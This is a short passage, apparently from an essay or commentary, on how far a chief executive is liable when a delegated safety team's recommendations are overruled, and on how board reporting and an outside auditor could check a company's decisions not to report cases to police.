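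The chief executive cannot review every case, and the Bemba majority's approach to delegated inquiries suggests a fair limit on personal liability. An executive who sets up a capable team and gives it real authority should not be punished because the team misjudges one user. But if the executive learns that managers keep overruling the team without good reason, and has the power to stop them, delegation becomes a weak defence. Regular reports to the board, including the recommendations that managers rejected, would make such a pattern hard to miss.

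Internal procedures like these cannot fully resolve Tim Marple's complaint about centralised authority over safety, because the company still employs everyone involved. An outside auditor could do more by checking a sample of the cases the company decided not to report to the police.
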